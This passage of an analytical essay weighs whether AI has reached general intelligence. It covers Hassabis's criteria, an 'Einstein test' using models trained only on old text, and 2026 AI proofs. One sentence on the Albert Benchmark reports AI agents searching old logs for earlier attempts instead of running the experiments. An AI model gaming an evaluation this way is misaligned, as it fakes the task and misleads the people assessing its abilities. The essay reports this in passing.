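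The ratio barely changed between GPT-4 and Mythos, even though the length of task that a model finishes half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. This is good evidence that one kind of unreliability has persisted despite this progress, though it matters less as tasks get longer. If a model could finish half of all year-long tasks and the ratio stayed the same, it would finish 80% of tasks lasting about ten weeks, which is longer than most people work without anyone checking on them. The ratio also comes from software tasks, so we can't infer from it whether the same models would fail a reworded school problem.

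### People are uneven too

Nobody is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues compare models with groups of people and call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the usual human pattern. They also treat AGI as a minimum level of ability across all areas, which allows for greater ability in some. A model could then be superhuman at mathematics and only adequate at everything else without its unevenness disqualifying it.

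This objection is strongest when Hassabis sets the minimum very high. When he rejected OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as PhD-level, he said general intelligence should mean "performing across the board at the PhD level", which no human does.

People also make the sort of mistake he describes. Epoch AI compared the flagstone error to the mistakes people make on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions are designed to have an appealing but wrong answer. If one such error ruled out general intelligence, humans would not have it, and they are Hassabis's only proven example of it. So his claim that a general intelligence would never fail an easy problem is false if taken literally.

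A weaker version of Hassabis's argument holds, which is that an Olympiad gold medal does not show that an AI system has general intelligence. Fourati notes from research on intelligence tests that people who do well in one broad mental ability tend to do well in the others. A medal is therefore excellent evidence that a teenager can also do school arithmetic, follow instructions and notice when an answer makes no sense. It is much weaker evidence about an AI system, whose developers may have trained it intensively on competition problems. But it doesn't follow that a system lacks general intelligence if it makes an elementary mistake.

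### The case that current models are already general

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AI had already reached general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, who covered the article for the University of California, reports that they do not require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike design. They sort the evidence into three ascending levels: adequate conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as Olympiad gold and PhD-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They think leading models have reached the first two, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third because few humans reach it.

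They also complain of a double standard, since people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered this in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argued that when we judge another person by their behavior, we also know that a human brain produced it. A table listing a reply to every possible question could give the same answers without any intelligence, so we can reasonably consider where a machine's answers come from. This justifies asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person, but Maudlin's example does not show that current models lack general intelligence.

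Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro published a reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that Chen and colleagues mistake high benchmark scores for robust ability. Some of their evidence is now dated, because they played down AI proofs of open problems that more famous ones have since surpassed. Their best example is a 2025 study of medical AI, in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the test. A model that answers correctly without information it should need must be relying on something else, such as a familiar pattern in the questions. This is the fault Hassabis has in mind when he talks about reworded problems.

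Chen and colleagues are persuasive about gaps between abilities, because every person has them, but less persuasive about errors. They point out that humans also have false memories and biases, but this shows only that both humans and models make mistakes, not how often they make them or how easily people can predict them. One reader of Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge ends. If a model can't, its users have to check everything, including the easy parts.

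## Must AGI be able to invent new science?

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Hassabis thinks a system must be able to make revolutionary discoveries to count as generally intelligent. He considers answering other people's questions, however hard, a lesser ability than raising new ones.

### Solving and proposing

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody believes but has not proved. At Davos, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that coming up with a "breakthrough conjecture" is much harder than solving one, and that current systems were nowhere near coming up with one. AI had by then begun to solve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician. Hassabis was glad of this but said it did not matter how many a system solved. He thought solving them was far from true invention, or from what Srinivasa Ramanujan could have done. Ramanujan is a good example because he filled notebooks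 with formulas, mostly without proofs, that other mathematicians spent decades proving. 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) makes the same point, that the next hurdle for AI is to start asking questions.

Hassabis also requires AGI to be able to invent a new genre of art. This is hard to test, because a genre exists only once other artists take it up. Picasso painted *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* in 1907, and it counts as a beginning of Cubism partly because of what Georges Braque and others did afterwards. If a machine produced an equally strange picture tomorrow, nobody could say yet whether it had started a genre.

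A simple program can print thousands of conjectures, and mathematicians may need decades to find out which ones matter. An examiner can avoid the wait by testing whether a machine can rediscover something already known to be important.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis proposed such a test in New Delhi in February 2026. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Hassabis would train a language model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala gives the same version in October. 程 gives a cut-off of 1901 and a larger target, Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and E = mc². 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) also uses 1901 but mentions only special relativity. 程 also dates the 1901 version to February, which conflicts with 张's account. Hassabis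 may have used different dates on different occasions.

In 1901, the puzzle behind special relativity was already well known. Maxwell's equations gave light a fixed speed, while in Newton's mechanics speeds add up. Physicists assumed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, but Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by supposing that moving objects shrink in their direction of travel. Einstein instead gave up the idea that time is the same for everyone. The time t′ for an observer moving at speed v is

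t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where t and x are the time and position of an event for an observer at rest, and c is the speed of light. Joseph Larmor had printed essentially this formula in 1900. But as Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, points out, predecessors such as Henri Poincaré treated t′ as "fictitious time", whereas Einstein said that it was simply time. A model could therefore copy the right equation from an old book and still miss the theory.

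General relativity was a bigger step. By the end of 1911, physicists and mathematicians had these materials for it:

- **Special relativity**, which Hermann Minkowski had rewritten in 1908 as a geometry of four-dimensional spacetime.
- **The equivalence principle**, Einstein's idea of 1907 that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from steady acceleration. It depends on all bodies falling alike, and Zahavy notes that Loránd Eötvös had confirmed the underlying equality of gravitational and inertial mass to about one part in a billion.
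- **Mercury's orbit**, which turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had tried to explain this with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan.
- **Riemann's geometry** of curved spaces, from 1854, along with the calculus that Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita later developed for it.

Einstein still had to see that these belonged together. In 1912, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, he began to describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime. This meant replacing Newton's single gravitational potential with ten functions, written g_μν, that determine distances and times near each point. He also needed equations for how matter produces the curvature. He and Grossmann considered something close to the right answer, rejected it, and in 1913 published a theory that gave Mercury an extra 18 arcseconds instead of 43. In November 1915 Einstein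 arrived at

R_μν − ½R g_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the energy and momentum of matter. G is Newton's gravitational constant. Einstein had calculated the correct figure for Mercury a week before he presented this final form.

So in the 1911 version, the machine starts with Einstein's own best idea and has to do what took him about four more years.

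### What a fair trial needs

The machine needs enough old text to become competent. Several groups have trained language models on historical text alone, though mostly for other purposes. The largest in the table below is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026), and the independent researcher Michael Hla built GPT-1900. Luo and colleagues tested all three on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, on which guessing would score about 25%. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are words or parts of words.

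| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Tokens of text | School science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%. Some of the gap may come from questions about things nobody knew in 1900 or 1930, but these models are a long way from doing research in physics. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems that proved theorems in 2026.

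The quality of the text also matters. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine scans of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Language is another obstacle, because all three models learned mainly from English, while Einstein and many of the people he drew on published in German. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of the TypewriterLM text, although its books also cover science.

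Later knowledge must not leak into the model, but this is hard to prevent. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction. Knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War leaked into talkie, despite its 1930 cut-off. More later knowledge can enter when developers train a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge talkie's replies and to chat with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter, drawing TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents and rejecting any answer with words not found in its source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the".

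Leakage could easily produce a false pass. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of deriving general relativity on its own and a 5% chance of having learned it from modern text left in its training data. If it then produces the theory, leakage is about five times as likely an explanation as discovery.

The examiner also has to limit hints. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity already tells the machine which problem to solve, and suggesting curved spacetime gives away most of the solution. Access to mathematical references seems fair, because Einstein had help with the mathematics from Marcel Grossmann.

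Finally, the grading rule must require more than a famous formula or number. In 1898 Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published a formula that gives exactly the right result for Mercury, but he derived it from a faulty theory of gravity. A model could find his formula in the old literature. The bending of starlight near the Sun is a better check. In 1911 Einstein predicted a bend of 0.83 arcseconds, and his finished theory gives about twice that, because space is curved as well as time. A good rule would require the machine to commit to one theory, recover Newton's law as an approximation, explain Mercury without an adjustable constant, and predict the larger bending of light. If the machine could submit any number of theories, a human grader could end up doing the difficult part, which is picking out the right one.

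### Hla's trial

Hla came closest to this test with a project called Machina Mirabilis. 张 reports that Hla wanted a model with only pre-1900 knowledge to come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described the photoelectric effect and other observations to the model and gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which illustrates the equivalence principle. In one response about the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop this further. It failed most of the time, and often imitated the phrasing of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

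*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes a similar split in its own small model, GPT-1914, which was better than a modern model at period style but less coherent.

Hla's hints gave the model a lot of help. The elevator experiment gives a model from 1900 an idea that Einstein had only in 1907. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes another version, which Hla trained with rewards to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. The model learns from this training which observations matter and that the old theory cannot explain them. Physicists at the time had to work out much of this for themselves.

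The failure is still weak evidence about AI in general. On the school science questions, GPT-1900 did worse than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that scored 50.8%. Hla also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens with a later cut-off, but it has the same number of parameters as GPT-1900.

Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question about relativity but gave talkie an easier task. They showed it example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. It sometimes succeeded, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best answer, it turned a program for encoding a cipher into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

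### The proofs of 2026

The strongest evidence of machine creativity comes from mathematics, where modern models can use everything they learned in training. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. 张 quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, who called this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. Mullainathan added that it still combined ideas from the existing literature.

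Larger results followed. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which means computer scientists expect that no fast method can do it. In his October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

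These proofs show that AI can solve problems at the highest level. They do not meet Hassabis's demand for a breakthrough conjecture, because Bernhard Riemann and Subhash Khot posed the questions. Hassabis was already asking for new hypotheses in January 2025, so he did not invent this demand to dismiss the proofs.

But the construction Moshkovitz described makes his distinction less clear. Mathematicians often invent their most important ideas while trying to solve somebody else's problem. Évariste Galois began developing group theory while studying which polynomial equations can be solved using arithmetic and roots. General relativity also answered an existing question, how to reconcile gravity with special relativity. Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström published rival answers before Einstein finished his. If Einstein's theory counts as invention, an idea can be original even when someone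 else posed the problem.

No one has yet tested whether a machine can choose a question that turns out to matter, or propose a new theory of nature. Invention is also easier in mathematics than in natural science, because a computer can check a finished proof. Einstein could check general relativity against Mercury's orbit in 1915, but astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight until 1919.

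Hassabis made his remark about Erdős problems before any of these results. The Wall Street Journal profile appeared in October, about two weeks after the Unique Games proof, but neither Kanchwala's account of the profile nor 程's includes a comment from him on that proof. The Riemann proof came after the profile. We therefore cannot tell from his January and October statements what he thinks of the autumn's mathematics.

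### Can old data supply a new framework?

Some critics think a language model would fail the Einstein test no matter how much old text it was trained on. 虎嗅网 bases this on the work of the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts and standards, and that a revolution replaces it. On this view, a model trained on old physics would identify the conflict over the speed of light but try to resolve it within the old rules, as Lorentz did. It might list absolute time among the assumptions to drop, but it would judge plausibility based on texts that assumed absolute time.

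Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, makes a more precise version of the argument. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, so one could plausibly work out the consequences of general relativity if somebody supplied Einstein's assumptions. But induction could not have produced those assumptions, because Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. Zahavy concludes that language models are structurally incapable of inventing such assumptions. He thinks Einstein did so by imagining physical situations, and that a machine would need a realistic world model to do the same.

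张 describes a test of a related weakness, in which Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something useful, but instead of finding the law of gravity, it produced a different wrong law for each system. This shows that a model can learn patterns in orbits without learning the law behind them. It is weaker evidence about a modern reasoning model that can propose an equation, test it on every system and discard it.

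Einstein had no later data to work from, and 虎嗅网 concedes that he had no more material than his colleagues, so the claim that old data cannot contain a new framework would rule out his discovery too. The objection has to be about what a machine can do with the material. Zahavy offers such an account, but the history of general relativity weakens his case that no language model could make the jump. Einstein tried candidate equations, checked them against Newton's law and the conservation of energy, and rejected some for mistaken reasons. A machine could do much of that search. It is less clear that a machine would choose the right principles to guide it, such as the equivalence principle, and the 1911 version does not test this because it supplies that principle.

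### One discovery or many?

A machine's success on a single historical case can be strong evidence if the examiners have ruled out leakage, because nobody arrives at Einstein's equations by luck. Failure is much weaker evidence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find them. Success would still not be enough for AGI by Hassabis's own definition, because the same system might make elementary mistakes elsewhere.

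Testing models on many discoveries would make failures more informative. Levine and colleagues suggest using inventions and papers that came after talkie's cut-off, including Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues give modern models landmark discoveries rewritten as puzzles without their usual technical terms. This method doesn't need a model trained only on old text, but a modern model may recognise the idea behind the new wording, and the puzzle's writer has already chosen the question for it.

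Researchers can also avoid historical leakage by testing AI in invented worlds whose laws aren't in any book. In the Albert Benchmark from ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, AI agents experiment in simulated worlds to find their hidden rules. In early runs, however, some agents searched old logs for previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. A designer also thought of the rules in these worlds, so success would be good evidence of scientific reasoning but weaker evidence of the ability to rethink what space and time are.

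### Would a machine that passed be superintelligent?

Hassabis answered Kantrowitz that inventing a theory is rare but "possible with the human brain architecture". This argument works for each talent on his list separately, but not for one system that must have them all. It is also hard to apply to a machine. We credit ordinary people with some of Einstein's potential because their brains resemble his, and even that is generous. A machine doesn't have a brain like Einstein's, so in practice examiners would have to see it invent something, which we require of almost no human.

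The comparison is fairer if it involves many runs of the same system. A company can run millions of copies of a model, and a population of millions of people occasionally produces a great theorist. Hassabis could require that some of those runs produce an important new theory and that the system recognise it among the failures. That would still be a human standard, but it would compare the system to a scientific community rather than a single mind.
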